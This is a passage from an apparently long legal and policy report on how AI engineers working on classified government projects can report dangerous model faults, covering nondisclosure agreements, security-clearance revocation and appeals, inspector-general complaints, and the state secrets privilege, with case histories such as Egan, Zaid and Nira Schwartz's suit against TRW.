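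A separate rule bars agencies from giving contracts to a company whose confidentiality agreements stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to an authorized federal investigator. The rule doesn't change the SF-312, the government's standard agreement on classified information. It also doesn't mention safety, so it does little for an engineer worried about a dangerous model if the employer has been honest about it.

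The Trump administration has introduced a standard nondisclosure document for federal employees. In June 2026, a coalition of press groups urged the administration to withdraw the proposal, which critics said could discourage whistleblowers and limit contact with journalists (Brown, 2026, *SPJ Coalition Urges Trump Administration to Withdraw Federal Worker NDA Proposal*). Virginia Democrats responded in September with a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if they are disciplined for breaking such agreements (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

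The Office of Personnel Management finalized a nondisclosure agreement for government employees in December, after changing it from a contract to a certification. Wagner (2026) reports in *OPM finalizes NDA, albeit with concessions* that lawyers warned it would still discourage whistleblowers. An AI company's engineer would apparently not have to sign it, but it could still affect her case by making the civil servants who use the model less willing to confirm what she saw.

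### Permission for one subject

The government can also authorize people to discuss one secret subject with a particular group. On September 14, 2026, the Pentagon did this for unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official term for UFOs. It issued a legal waiver for current and former civilian staff, service members and contractors who have had access to defense information on the subject. The waiver lets them share that information with representatives of PURSUE, a Trump administration project that gathers government UAP records for possible release.

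The Pentagon's waiver for UAP whistleblowers overrides the civil and administrative penalties in ordinary nondisclosure agreements and special access program agreements, according to *Pentagon offers new 'targeted legal relief' for UAP whistleblowers* (Vincent, 2026). It applies only to communications with PURSUE representatives, so it would not protect a witness who told the same story to a reporter or her own senator. Officials said they issued it because potential witnesses had worried about legal liability and losing their clearances.

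Engineers on classified AI projects have the same worries. A similar waiver could let them speak to a small cleared team that knew how to read model logs. The team, rather than the engineer, could then decide which inspector general or program office should handle a fault. The waiver would not require a public-interest defense, because passing information to someone the government has authorized to receive it is not a leak.

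The UAP waiver also has weaknesses that an AI version would need to avoid. The Pentagon did not identify the PURSUE representatives when Vincent asked about the waiver, so a witness may have trouble checking who is entitled to hear her. As the Pentagon announced it, the waiver covers penalties under government agreements, but an AI engineer also needs protection from her employer. Congress had already gone further in 2022, when it authorized people to report to the Pentagon's UAP office despite their nondisclosure agreements and banned reprisals against them, including by contractors. It has not passed a similar law for AI.

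## Losing a clearance or site access

An engineer can report a fault to an authorized person in an approved room and still lose her job because the government has ended her access. If the Army command closes her account on its network, her company can dismiss her for having no work to do, without mentioning her report. That reason is hard to challenge because it would be true. Under the contributing-factor test, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, and the loss of her clearance is some of the strongest evidence it could offer.

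### Four ways to lose access

An agency can suspend or revoke the engineer's clearance, take her out of a compartment, or ask her company to remove her from the contract. The company can also withdraw its sponsorship, which means telling the government that she no longer needs access. The table divides the first two events further because the agency's obligations to her depend on its reason.

| Event | What the engineer normally gets | Is there a decision to appeal? |
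|---|---|---|
| Agency suspends her clearance to investigate | Little until the agency decides whether to revoke it | No, for up to a year |
| Agency revokes her clearance | Written reasons and a hearing | Yes |
| Agency finds her ineligible for compartmented information | Written notice and a chance to respond | Yes |
| Program manager decides she no longer needs a compartment | Nothing | No |
| Agency asks the company to take her off the contract | Nothing | No |
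| Company withdraws sponsorship | Nothing | No |

Contractor employees have a right to a hearing because of a case brought by William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who helped run a company that worked for the Navy. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his access based on statements from informants he never got to question. He lost his job and became a draftsman at about a quarter of his old salary. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded with Executive Order 10865. As the federal district court in Washington noted in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the order requires agencies to give contractor employees written reasons, a chance to respond in person and an opportunity to cross-examine witnesses against them before a final decision to revoke their access.

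For defense work, an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals holds the hearing. The engineer has 20 days to answer the government's statement of reasons and, if she loses, 15 days to appeal to a board in the same office. The judge asks whether her access is clearly consistent with national security and must resolve any doubt against her, but does not have to decide whether the agency opened the case to punish her.

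The Defense Department's directive on these hearings excludes compartmented information, special access programs, and interim clearances. Interim clearances let new staff start work before their background investigations are finished, so a company that has recently taken on classified work may have many engineers who hold them.

### When the company withdraws sponsorship

In the hypothetical case, the company took the engineer off the Army project on June 29, 2026. If it also told the government that she no longer needed access, her access ended without any official having to rule on her eligibility. That eligibility normally stays on file, and another cleared employer can generally reactivate it within about two years.

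An engineer is much worse off if the company files a security report about her before dismissing her. Companies must tell the government about information that casts doubt on a cleared employee. For example, her manager might report on June 26 that she left a classified terminal unlocked. The department then suspends her clearance, and the company dismisses her on July 1. Clearance cases normally stop when the person no longer needs access, so her record would show an unresolved concern that nobody is investigating, and a new employer may not want to sponsor her to get it resolved.

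Under an exception in the directive, she can ask in writing for her case to continue after she loses her job if the department has suspended her clearance. A case also continues if a hearing has begun or the department has issued a decision. She would need to learn about the exception quickly, probably from a lawyer who specializes in clearances.

An engineer whose company withdraws its sponsorship has nothing to appeal, but the withdrawal may be the easiest of these events to challenge as reprisal. The company made the decision, so a jury could examine its reasons without second-guessing an agency. The defense contractor statute forbids discrimination short of dismissal, which should include cutting off a whistleblower's access without a business reason.

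### Badges and requests to remove someone

Rachel Brawner cooked at a privately run cafeteria inside a Navy weapons plant in Washington. In 1956 a security officer took away her badge, saying only that she had failed to meet the plant's security requirements. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that the Constitution did not entitle her to specific reasons or a hearing. She had lost access to one site, and her employer had offered her work at another restaurant. The Court assumed that the Navy could not have excluded her for being a Democrat or a Methodist. But a worker who is given no detailed reason will have trouble proving that the real one was forbidden.

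A contractor employee may have a better case if the government's action shuts her out of more than one workplace. The State Department told a company that counterintelligence concerns made one of its Russian translators ineligible to work on a contract, and the company fired her. In *Kartseva v. Department of State* (1994), a federal appeals court held that she might be entitled to notice and a chance to respond if the department's decision formally barred her from other government contracts or effectively ended her career as a translator. An AI engineer would find it difficult to prove that her career had effectively ended, because she could probably get a well-paid commercial job quickly.

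If an Army official asks the company to remove the engineer, only a binding directive might excuse the company under the defense contractor statute. A phone call suggesting that she is "not a good fit" should not excuse it, but she may never find out about the call.

### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

Courts are reluctant to review clearance decisions mainly because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a base in Washington State that repaired nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance in 1983 because of convictions for assault and for having a gun as a felon. He had also failed to disclose two earlier convictions and had admitted past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him.

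Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Supreme Court held, 5 to 3, that the board could not review the substance of the denial. The board could check only whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job needed one, and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures.

Justice Harry Blackmun gave two main reasons. The president's authority over secrets comes from the Constitution, including his role as commander in chief, and does not depend on Congress. Granting a clearance also means predicting what someone might do under pressure, and Blackmun thought that an "outside nonexpert body" could not sensibly decide how much risk an agency should accept. He wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, but also that courts traditionally stay out of such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

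In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) pointed out that the case began as a dispute about what Congress had intended, and argued that officials had since used it to claim much wider presidential power. Courts have also extended *Egan*. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington applied it to constitutional claims as well as claims under employment law.

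The FBI revoked employee Jason Lee's clearance after he failed polygraph tests in 2013 and 2014. He appealed to a Justice Department committee, which ordered a third test in 2018. Before that test, he admitted having been a source for news articles about what he considered improper polygraph practices at the bureau. He then refused to answer more questions about what he had told reporters. The committee upheld the revocation, and the FBI fired him. Lee argued that the revocation was retaliation for whistleblowing, as Singh recounts in *National Security or Nothing to See*, and also alleged discrimination. The court held that it could not consider these claims because they all challenged the basis for the revocation.

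Contractor employees have faced the same obstacle. In *El-Ganayni v. Department of Energy* (2010), a physicist at a contractor-run nuclear laboratory in Pennsylvania claimed that the department had revoked his clearance because he criticized the FBI and American foreign policy. Another appeals court ruled that it could not decide his free speech claim without examining the merits of the revocation, which it had no power to review. An engineer at Los Alamos who brought such a claim could expect a similar ruling.

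### Private employers and false reports

Private employers sometimes make access decisions on an agency's behalf. In *Beattie v. Boeing* (1994), an employee who had lost access to Boeing's work on new presidential aircraft claimed retaliation for protected speech. The appeals court applied *Egan* despite Boeing's involvement in the decision, because Boeing was using security authority that the Air Force had delegated to it. An AI company might rely on *Beattie* if its security officer, acting under an agency's rules, barred an engineer from a secure room.

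*Egan* gives employers less protection for ordinary personnel decisions. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), the appeals court that covers California let an engineer of Iranian descent pursue a discrimination claim against Raytheon, which had fired him after the government denied him a clearance. He said Raytheon had kept non-Iranian engineers who had lost their clearances. The court could accept the government's denial as final and still examine whether Raytheon really required a clearance for the job.

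The engineer at the Army command could make the same argument under the defense contractor statute. A large AI company usually has plenty of other work to offer her, whereas Egan's base had none for him. If six of her colleagues lost access over two years and the company moved five of them to commercial projects, it would have trouble proving that it had to dismiss her when she lost hers.

Employees may also be able to avoid *Egan* by challenging the accusation that started the case. Wilfred Rattigan, who headed the FBI's office in Saudi Arabia, complained of discrimination, and FBI officials later reported him as a possible security risk. The bureau's security staff investigated and let him keep his clearance. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the appeals court in Washington held that an employee can sue over such a report if the people who made it knew it was false. The court reasoned that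 *Egan* protects the judgment of trained security staff, and that a jury can decide whether someone lied to them without repeating their work.

The court required a knowing lie because it did not want to discourage people from passing on honest suspicions. Rattigan eventually lost because he lacked evidence that the person who wrote the report knew it was untrue. His case would help the engineer if her manager invented a story about her copying secret logs, but not if she really had left the terminal unlocked and the manager had ignored the same lapse by everyone else. Selective enforcement is probably the more common danger, since almost anyone who works on a classified network long enough will break some rule.

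Where an engineer sues also matters. The appeals court that covers Maryland, where the NSA is based, refused in *Becerra v. Dalton* (1996) to distinguish between starting a security investigation and denying a clearance. In *Becker v. Philco* (1967), it held that employees could not sue a defense contractor for defamation over security reports the contractor had to make to the government.

### The ban on clearance reprisal

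Congress did provide otherwise, to use Blackmun's phrase, but without allowing judicial review. Section 3341(j) of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title forbids agency staff to act against an employee's clearance or access in retaliation for a protected disclosure. It applies across the executive branch, so it covers the engineer at the Army command, the NSA or Los Alamos. Congress extended the protection to contractor employees in January 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019).

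The ban covers more than formal revocations, because the statute defines an "access determination" to include whether a person needs to know the information. An engineer could therefore invoke the ban against an official who removed her from a compartment as punishment. But the law binds only agency staff, so a company does not break it by withdrawing sponsorship or filing a spiteful security report.

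The permitted recipients include a supervisor in the engineer's direct chain of command, an inspector general and the head of the contracting agency, but not her company's compliance office. So her objection to her manager probably counts here, but under the defense contractor statute she relies mainly on the copy she sent to the compliance office.

Official guidance understates the protection in section 3341(j), which covers reports of ordinary mismanagement and violations of any federal law. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a guide on the inspectors general's shared website, says that to be protected, contractor employees must report matters such as gross mismanagement of a contract or a violation of law related to a contract. That is the test in the defense and civilian contractor statutes. An engineer who relied on the guide might therefore decide against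 filing a valid complaint.

If an agency revokes her clearance, the procedure runs as follows:

- She has 90 days from the notice to appeal within the agency that holds the contract. The agency can accept a late appeal if, for example, she shows that she never received the notice.
- The agency's inspector general, or the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, gathers the facts and normally reports to the agency head within 180 days.
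- If her disclosure contributed to the revocation, the agency must show that it would probably have revoked the clearance anyway. The person deciding must give the "utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat.
- If she wins, the agency must put her as nearly as practicable in the position she would have held. That can include back pay and up to $300,000 in compensatory damages.
- If she loses, she has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence, who must notify the congressional intelligence committees when deciding the appeal.

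The agency has an easier burden than a company does under the defense contractor statute, which requires clear and convincing evidence. *Lee* left room for Congress to restrict the president's power over clearances if it does so clearly. Section 3341(j) is clear about what officials may not do, but it also clearly gives an engineer no right to take the result to court.

A suspension avoids most of the procedure. If the agency suspended an engineer's clearance to investigate her, she might have no right to appeal for a year. Few companies would pay her to wait that long. The agency head can also extend the suspension by certifying that this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security.

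Even if an engineer wins her case, the agency can restore only her clearance. Section 3341(j) does not let the agency order her former employer to rehire her.

### Mark Zaid and the revocations of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of several people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Other orders suspended clearances at law firms that had opposed him. In August 2026, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said he would sue to recover his clearance, as reported in Newsday's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his* (2026).

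Mark Zaid, the lawyer for the Ukraine whistleblower, was also on the March list. He had held a clearance for more than two decades. The president gave the "national interest" as the reason in his memorandum. No agency assessed whether Zaid posed a risk, and the government admitted it had not followed its usual procedures.

On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to stop applying the memorandum to Zaid. He read *Egan* and *Lee* as barring review of an individual security judgment, but not of the method an agency uses to reach one. The government had made no such judgment about Zaid. Ali found that Zaid lost his clearance only because he had represented whistleblowers and other clients opposed to the government. He concluded that the revocation probably violated Zaid's rights to free speech and due process, and his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

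The government said it would obey the ruling while it appealed, but did not rule out intelligence agencies revoking the clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. The appeals court in Washington heard the case on May 14, 2026, together with the government's appeals over the law firms. A government lawyer argued that courts could not review a president's revocation even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*).

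Judge Neomi Rao asked what would happen if a president canceled the existing procedures and then revoked one person's clearance. Zaid's lawyer replied that a court could still examine how the president had acted, according to Law&Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The case has settled little for engineers, because Ali's order is preliminary and protects only Zaid. The order also depends on the complete absence of an individual assessment, which is unusual. An agency that wanted to punish an engineer could send her a statement of reasons, hold the hearing and cite a real but minor security lapse. She would then be in Lee's position rather than Zaid's. Following these steps can make a retaliatory revocation safer from review, although the resulting documents would at least give the engineer something to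 show an inspector general.

In April 2026, another appeals court held that *Egan* limits judicial review of clearances and rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that retaliation had stalled his clearance (Bloomberg Law, *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied*, 2026). In a July case about dismissals rather than clearances, a different appeals court required the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let dismissed intelligence officers appeal (Law360, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*).

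Judges have also deferred to the government on AI. In September, a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. An Anthropic engineer acting alone is unlikely to overcome that deference when the company, with its resources, could not.

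### Whether courts need to defer

Courts have the strongest reason to defer to an agency when the question is how much risk to accept. An agency may think there is a 3 percent chance that an engineer will leak the design of a weapon. A court that asked whether she would probably leak it would answer no and restore her access, but the agency could reasonably think that 3 percent is far too high. The agency may also have to act within hours, on information from a source it cannot name.

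None of that explains why an official should be free to act on a motive unrelated to risk. The government's answer about the bribe shows how broad its argument is. Under present law, the agency an engineer has accused can also suspend her, delay her appeal and make the threat assessment to which the decision-maker must defer.

Lee's case shows why it can be difficult to separate an agency's motive from the security risk. An employee who admits talking to reporters gives the agency both a reason to resent him and a plausible reason to distrust him, and a court could hardly weigh one without the other. An engineer who complained only to an inspector general has given no such reason for distrust, so a revocation soon afterwards deserves more suspicion.

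Congress could leave decisions about access to the agency and let a cleared tribunal outside it decide about compensation. If the tribunal found that an official had retaliated, it could order the agency to compensate the engineer, but the agency would never have to restore access to someone it distrusted. A serious objection is that officials might then hesitate to suspend someone dangerous. A rule that allowed immediate suspensions and penalized only proven retaliation would reduce that risk, and the existing $300,000 limit on damages would keep the cost to an agency small.

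## Investigations and lawsuits when the evidence is secret

An engineer who loses her job or her access usually must first complain to an inspector general, and at the NSA she may have no other recourse. The few published figures suggest that inspectors general rarely find in favor of contractor employees. If she can then sue, the government may withhold the evidence that would decide her case, which sometimes ends it.

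### How often complaints succeed

The Defense Department's inspector general closed nine reprisal investigations between April and September 2025 and substantiated one, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). In that case, a guard on a defense contract at a Honeywell site in Minneapolis had reported neglected security duties, falsified time records, illegal drug activity, and political and racist comments. The inspector general found that Honeywell had directed a subcontractor to remove the guard in reprisal.

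In August, the Air Force was still reviewing how to respond to the finding, and the matter remained open when the reporting period ended. In fiscal 2024, the office had reported an earlier finding against L.C. Industries, a contractor in Mississippi, but the Army had also taken no final action on it because of pending litigation.

The nine investigations included complaints from service members and civil servants, and the office did not say how many came from contractor employees or how long each investigation took. For the next half-year, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) counts 15 concluded investigations, but that total also includes investigations of misconduct by senior officials. A 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that about 85 percent of the inspector general's reprisal and senior-official investigations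 had missed their deadlines.

Older figures count contractor complaints separately. *The Stats Don't Lie*, a law firm blog post by Simmons, reports that the department received 274 reprisal complaints in an earlier six-month period, 54 of them under the defense contractor statute. Investigators looked into only a few and substantiated none. Simmons took this as good news, writing that "strong compliance programs work". A whistleblower's lawyer could instead see it as a sign that investigators were turning away valid complaints.

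GAO also studied the civilian contractor statute during its trial period and counted 127 reprisal complaints. According to the National Law Review's summary, inspectors general decided that the law did not cover 51 of them. They set aside another 32 for other reasons, such as a complaint being frivolous or already decided by another body. They investigated 44, and none of the investigations finished by then substantiated reprisal. Many of their findings never reached the agency head, although the law required it.

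Two in five complainants therefore failed because the law did not cover them, before anyone examined why the company had acted. An engineer could fail for the same reason if the company has only an other transaction agreement, or if the engineer found the fault while doing work for an intelligence agency.

GAO reported in 2020 that six inspectors general overseeing intelligence agencies had received 5,794 complaints of all kinds over two years and opened 960 investigations. The average time to close a case ranged from 113 to 410 days, depending on the office, and cases still open had been running for an average of 589 days. In 2018, The Daily Beast described an internal review that the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community never published. Staff had examined 190 reprisal cases at six agencies and found one in which the employee won, after 742 days.

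None of these figures shows how many people kept quiet. Suppose 100 engineers notice a serious fault, 40 say nothing, and 60 tell a manager. Their companies punish 10 of the 60, and 3 of those 10 file a complaint. If an inspector general upholds one complaint, the office can report a success rate of 33 percent, even though only one of the 10 punished engineers has won anything. The figures also leave out cases where the company fixed the fault and thanked the engineer, or paid her to settle.

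A low success rate is hard to interpret because many complaints are weak, but investigators may also struggle with the basic concepts. In one clearance case, the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that the employee's disclosures had not led to the decision. The Black Vault's *DoD IG Releases Final UAP Whistleblower Reprisal Report* describes internal messages in which clearance staff questioned what had counted as whistleblowing.

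### A study of 30 well-known cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, tried to learn what happens to whistleblowers from public accounts of their cases. They drew a random sample from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and spanned 15 industries. Intelligence was the most common, at 20 percent, and three cases involved the NSA. Beri spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields, such as the person's motives and the employer's response.

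Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The range reflects cases that the sources did not settle. Between 20 and 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13 percent received death threats. Half reported first to someone inside the organization, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. At least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

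An AI engineer cannot use these percentages to estimate her own odds. The sample contains only people whose allegations were heard, and they are mostly famous. Neither list would include an employee whose manager quietly fixed the problem or whose complaint an inspector general closed in a week. The sample is also so small that, even if the lists were representative, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39 to 73 percent.

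The study's sample suggests that whistleblowers often report to their employer first and go elsewhere when that fails. Going elsewhere is dangerous for a cleared engineer, because most of the people she might turn to cannot lawfully receive classified information.

Beri and Baker recommend an AI whistleblower office that would accept anonymous reports, advise people before they file and pay rewards. The advice would help an engineer on classified work if the advisers held clearances. Anonymity would help her less, because perhaps only five people might have access to the logs that show the fault, and her manager might already know which of them objected.

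### The firing of inspectors general

Four days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in one evening. They included Robert Storch at the Defense Department and Teri Donaldson at the Energy Department, whose offices would have handled complaints from the Army command and Los Alamos. In February he fired the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, whose office had criticized the administration's dismantling of the agency the day before.

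Federal law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump did neither when he fired inspectors general in January 2025. Eight of them sued, and that September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them, partly because he could then give the notice and fire them again a month later.

Steven Stebbins then ran the Defense Department's office as acting inspector general. Platte Moring, Trump's nominee, has since taken over. In September 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth also promised to overhaul how the department handles complaints and told senior officers there would be "no more anonymous complaints". Hegseth cannot change the inspector general's duty to investigate under the defense contractor statute.

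Most of the poor results described above came before the firings, so the firings don't explain them. The offices are also still working. The NSA's inspector general criticized the agency's nondisclosure agreements in August 2026. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists an investigation into a complaint that a government employee had told Goldbelt Integrated Logistics Services to take a contractor employee off a contract. The worker had made protected disclosures during a Navy investigation of that government employee. An AI engineer might need the same kind of investigation if an Army official asked her company to remove her from a contract.

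The danger is greatest when the White House cares about the case. An inspector general who upholds an engineer's complaint about a favored AI program risks being fired, and Reyes's ruling suggests that the inspector general may not get the job back even after winning in court. The Army engineer can still go to court after 210 days, whatever the inspector general does, but the NSA engineer depends on an investigator whom the president can fire and on the president to enforce the statute.

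### Taking secret evidence to court

A judge doesn't need a clearance, and the Justice Department has security officers who help courts store classified papers, so the judge can usually read the engineer's logs. Sealing a document hides it from the public, but a clerk's ordinary sealed file is not an approved place for classified material. The engineer should therefore file an unclassified complaint and let the court arrange a lawful way to receive the logs.

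The agency can keep secret evidence from a whistleblower's lawyer, even one with a clearance. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos employee, faced this problem when he sued to publish a book about China's nuclear program. A judge ordered the government to give his lawyer access to the manuscript. In *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), the appeals court in Washington reversed the order because the judge should first have tried to decide the case alone, using the government's secret explanations.

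In such a case, the judge hears only one side's account of the secret evidence, and the engineer's lawyer cannot point out any errors in it. If an official swore that the merged reports came from a faulty data feed rather than the model, the engineer might know that this was false but never learn that the official had said it.

Criminal defendants are better off than people who sue. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document. If the government refuses to release something the defense needs, the judge can dismiss the charge. No equivalent law covers civil cases, and the person who sued generally loses when secrecy makes a fair trial impossible.

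### When the state secrets privilege ends a case

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court when disclosing it would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three contractors' engineers had died in 1948 when a B-29 crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and their widows asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Court held that only the government can claim the privilege, and that the head of the department concerned must do so after personally considering the matter. A judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets.

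The Court accepted the government's claim without reading the report. The report, which the Air Force released decades later, described maintenance failures and contained very little about the secret equipment. The widows could still have gone to trial without the report, but they settled.

More often the fight is over whether a case can go on at all. Trenga (2018), a federal judge writing in a law journal, distinguishes three grounds for dismissal:

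- The person suing cannot establish the basic claim without privileged evidence.
- The defendant cannot present a valid defense without it.
- The subject of the case is itself a secret.

The engineer at the Army command might survive the first ground, because she could show a jury her dated objection, good reviews, dismissal letter and an unclassified description of the fault. The second ground would then be the most dangerous. Suppose the company says it fired her for taking details of a compartmented program into the wrong room. It would have to prove that by clear and convincing evidence, and the proof is secret. A defendant that cannot prove its defense normally loses, but here the judge could dismiss her case because the company might have won if it could have used the evidence.

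The company can't claim the privilege itself, but it can tell the government what the trial is likely to cover and ask it to intervene. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government has intervened in a significant number of cases against contractors. The engineer at the NSA has no clear right to sue under the statute that covers her, but if she brought a state-law claim, all three grounds could be used against her.

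Judges also worry that witnesses might accidentally reveal secrets. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1992) upheld the dismissal of a suit by the families of sailors killed when Iraqi missiles hit the frigate *Stark*. The families had sued the makers of the ship's defensive gun system. Following an earlier ruling, the court reasoned that plaintiffs have a strong incentive to press witnesses for as much secret detail as a judge will permit. A lawyer trying to show why a military AI model fails would have the same incentive, and an enemy could use a good description of the failure to fool the model.

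#### Sibel Edmonds

The privilege can defeat a whistleblower's lawsuit even when an official investigator believes her. The FBI dismissed Sibel Edmonds, a contract linguist, in March 2002 after she complained about poor translations and security lapses. In July 2004, Judge Reggie Walton threw out her lawsuit and said he could not explain his ruling further because doing so would expose secrets, according to Fox News' *FBI Whistleblower Suit Thrown Out*.

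The Justice Department's inspector general later supported the substance of her complaints and concluded that the FBI had retaliated against her. An appeals court still upheld the dismissal of her lawsuit after holding part of the hearing behind closed doors (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2005). An inspector general's finding can help an engineer persuade a jury only if the court allows her case to go to trial.

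#### How often courts dismiss

Scholars disagree about how readily courts end cases this way. Donohue argues in *Amicus Brief of Professor Laura K. Donohue* that they rarely do and often just exclude the evidence. The Justice Department promised in 2009 to use the privilege narrowly so that cases could continue where possible. Five years later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* that it knew of no case in which officials had done so. The article reported that Judge Trenga had refused to dismiss a challenge to the no-fly list despite the government's privilege claim.

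Under the same 2009 policy, the department said it would refer credible allegations of wrongdoing to an inspector general if the privilege ended the lawsuit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege*. An engineer who sued because an inspector general failed her could therefore have her allegations referred to an inspector general again.

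Two Supreme Court decisions from 2022 make the state secrets privilege harder to avoid. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, the Court held that information published by the press can remain a state secret if the government has never confirmed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege*. So news reports that Anthropic engineers worked inside the NSA might not be enough to let one of them discuss that work in court. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, the Court held that a surveillance law with its own procedure for reviewing secret evidence did not displace the privilege. The defense contractor statute has no such procedure, so an argument that its right to a jury trial overrides the privilege would be even weaker.

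### Nira Schwartz and the missile-defense software

The closest precedent for an AI engineer's case began in September 1995, when the defense contractor TRW hired Nira Schwartz as a senior engineer. TRW was writing software for a "kill vehicle", a device meant to destroy an enemy warhead in space. The enemy missile would also release decoys, such as balloons. An infrared sensor on the kill vehicle would measure the heat from each object, and the software would compare the measurements with the readings expected from a warhead or a decoy, then rank the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

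Schwartz evaluated a planned addition, the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, which was meant to extract more identifying features from noisy readings. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) gives the most detailed account of what followed. In February 1996, Schwartz told TRW that tests showed the Filter could not extract the key features from various objects an enemy might deploy. She demanded that the company inform the Defense Department and Rockwell, the contractor above TRW. TRW fired her in March.

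In April she sued under the False Claims Act, alleging that TRW had given false information or hidden facts to convince the government that the Filter met its requirements. She later added claims about the main software and a June 1997 flight test, after which TRW reported that the software had picked out a mock warhead from decoys.

#### The reviews

The Pentagon's criminal investigators examined her allegations for more than two years and relied on two groups for the technical work. The first was Nichols Research, a company that already helped the program office oversee the contracts. The lead investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the program office also brought in the Phase One Engineering Team, a panel of scientists from federally funded research centers.

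| Review | What it tested | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols, 1996 | Filter, on simulated signals | Unlikely to improve the software | Nichols's copy differed from TRW's design |
| Nichols, 1997 | Main software, in 48 simulations | Met requirements in nearly all cases | The software knew in advance what each object would look like |
| Nichols, 1998 | Filter, in a corrected copy | Could perform well against near-term threats | Did not test whether it helped find the warhead |
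| Phase One, 1999 | Copies of the main software's key functions, on flight data | Well designed, and matched TRW's results | Used about a third of the signals, which Boeing and TRW had already processed |

In 1996, eight months after TRW fired Schwartz, the government's own contractor, Nichols, found that the Filter worked only with a great deal of advance knowledge and was sensitive to noise. Nichols changed its view once it could talk to TRW's engineers and correct its copy, but the 1996 review is still good evidence that Schwartz's belief was reasonable when she reported it.

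Proving fraud was harder. GAO concluded that neither group had proved or disproved TRW's claim about the flight test, because neither had worked from the raw data. The Phase One team also called the software fragile, since it might fail if the real objects did not match the expected ones. The contractors had called the sensor's performance "excellent" although the sensor had not cooled properly and had often detected objects that were not there, but they had disclosed these problems to the program office in writing. They did not state in writing until April 1998 that their claim of success was based on about a third of the signals.

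According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, GAO found no fraud, and the Pentagon called the review irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a different design. Ghosroy (2005), who had worked on the review at GAO, wrote to Representative Howard Berman seeking to reopen its conclusions. GAO defended its work, saying that it had met the contractors' scientists, hired outside experts on the sensor and heard from Schwartz.

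#### The end of the lawsuit

In March 1999, the Justice Department decided not to join the suit. It relied mainly on the two technical reviews, but an Army command had also advised that the bills were not false claims because a research contract of this kind required only TRW's "best efforts". A second Army office recommended staying out, citing Schwartz's wishes and conversations with investigators. But the lead investigator told GAO he had made no such recommendation, and Justice officials agreed that Schwartz had always wanted their help. The Army lawyer on the case had not read either technical review.

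Schwartz continued without the government. In January 2000, a judge disqualified her from bringing the fraud claim on its behalf and dismissed that claim, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *U.S. Ex Rel. Schwartz v. TRW Inc* (2000). In the same order, the judge again refused to appoint a lawyer for her, and she was probably disqualified because she didn't have one. She kept the litigation going, and by then Nichols, which had reviewed her allegations, was also a defendant.

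The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, and in February 2003 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit. Berman and Senator Chuck Grassley, who had written the modern version of the False Claims Act, objected. Berman argued that the court could hear at least some of the allegations without secret documents because GAO had discussed the test at length in an unclassified report (Office of Congressman Howard Berman, *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets*, 2003).

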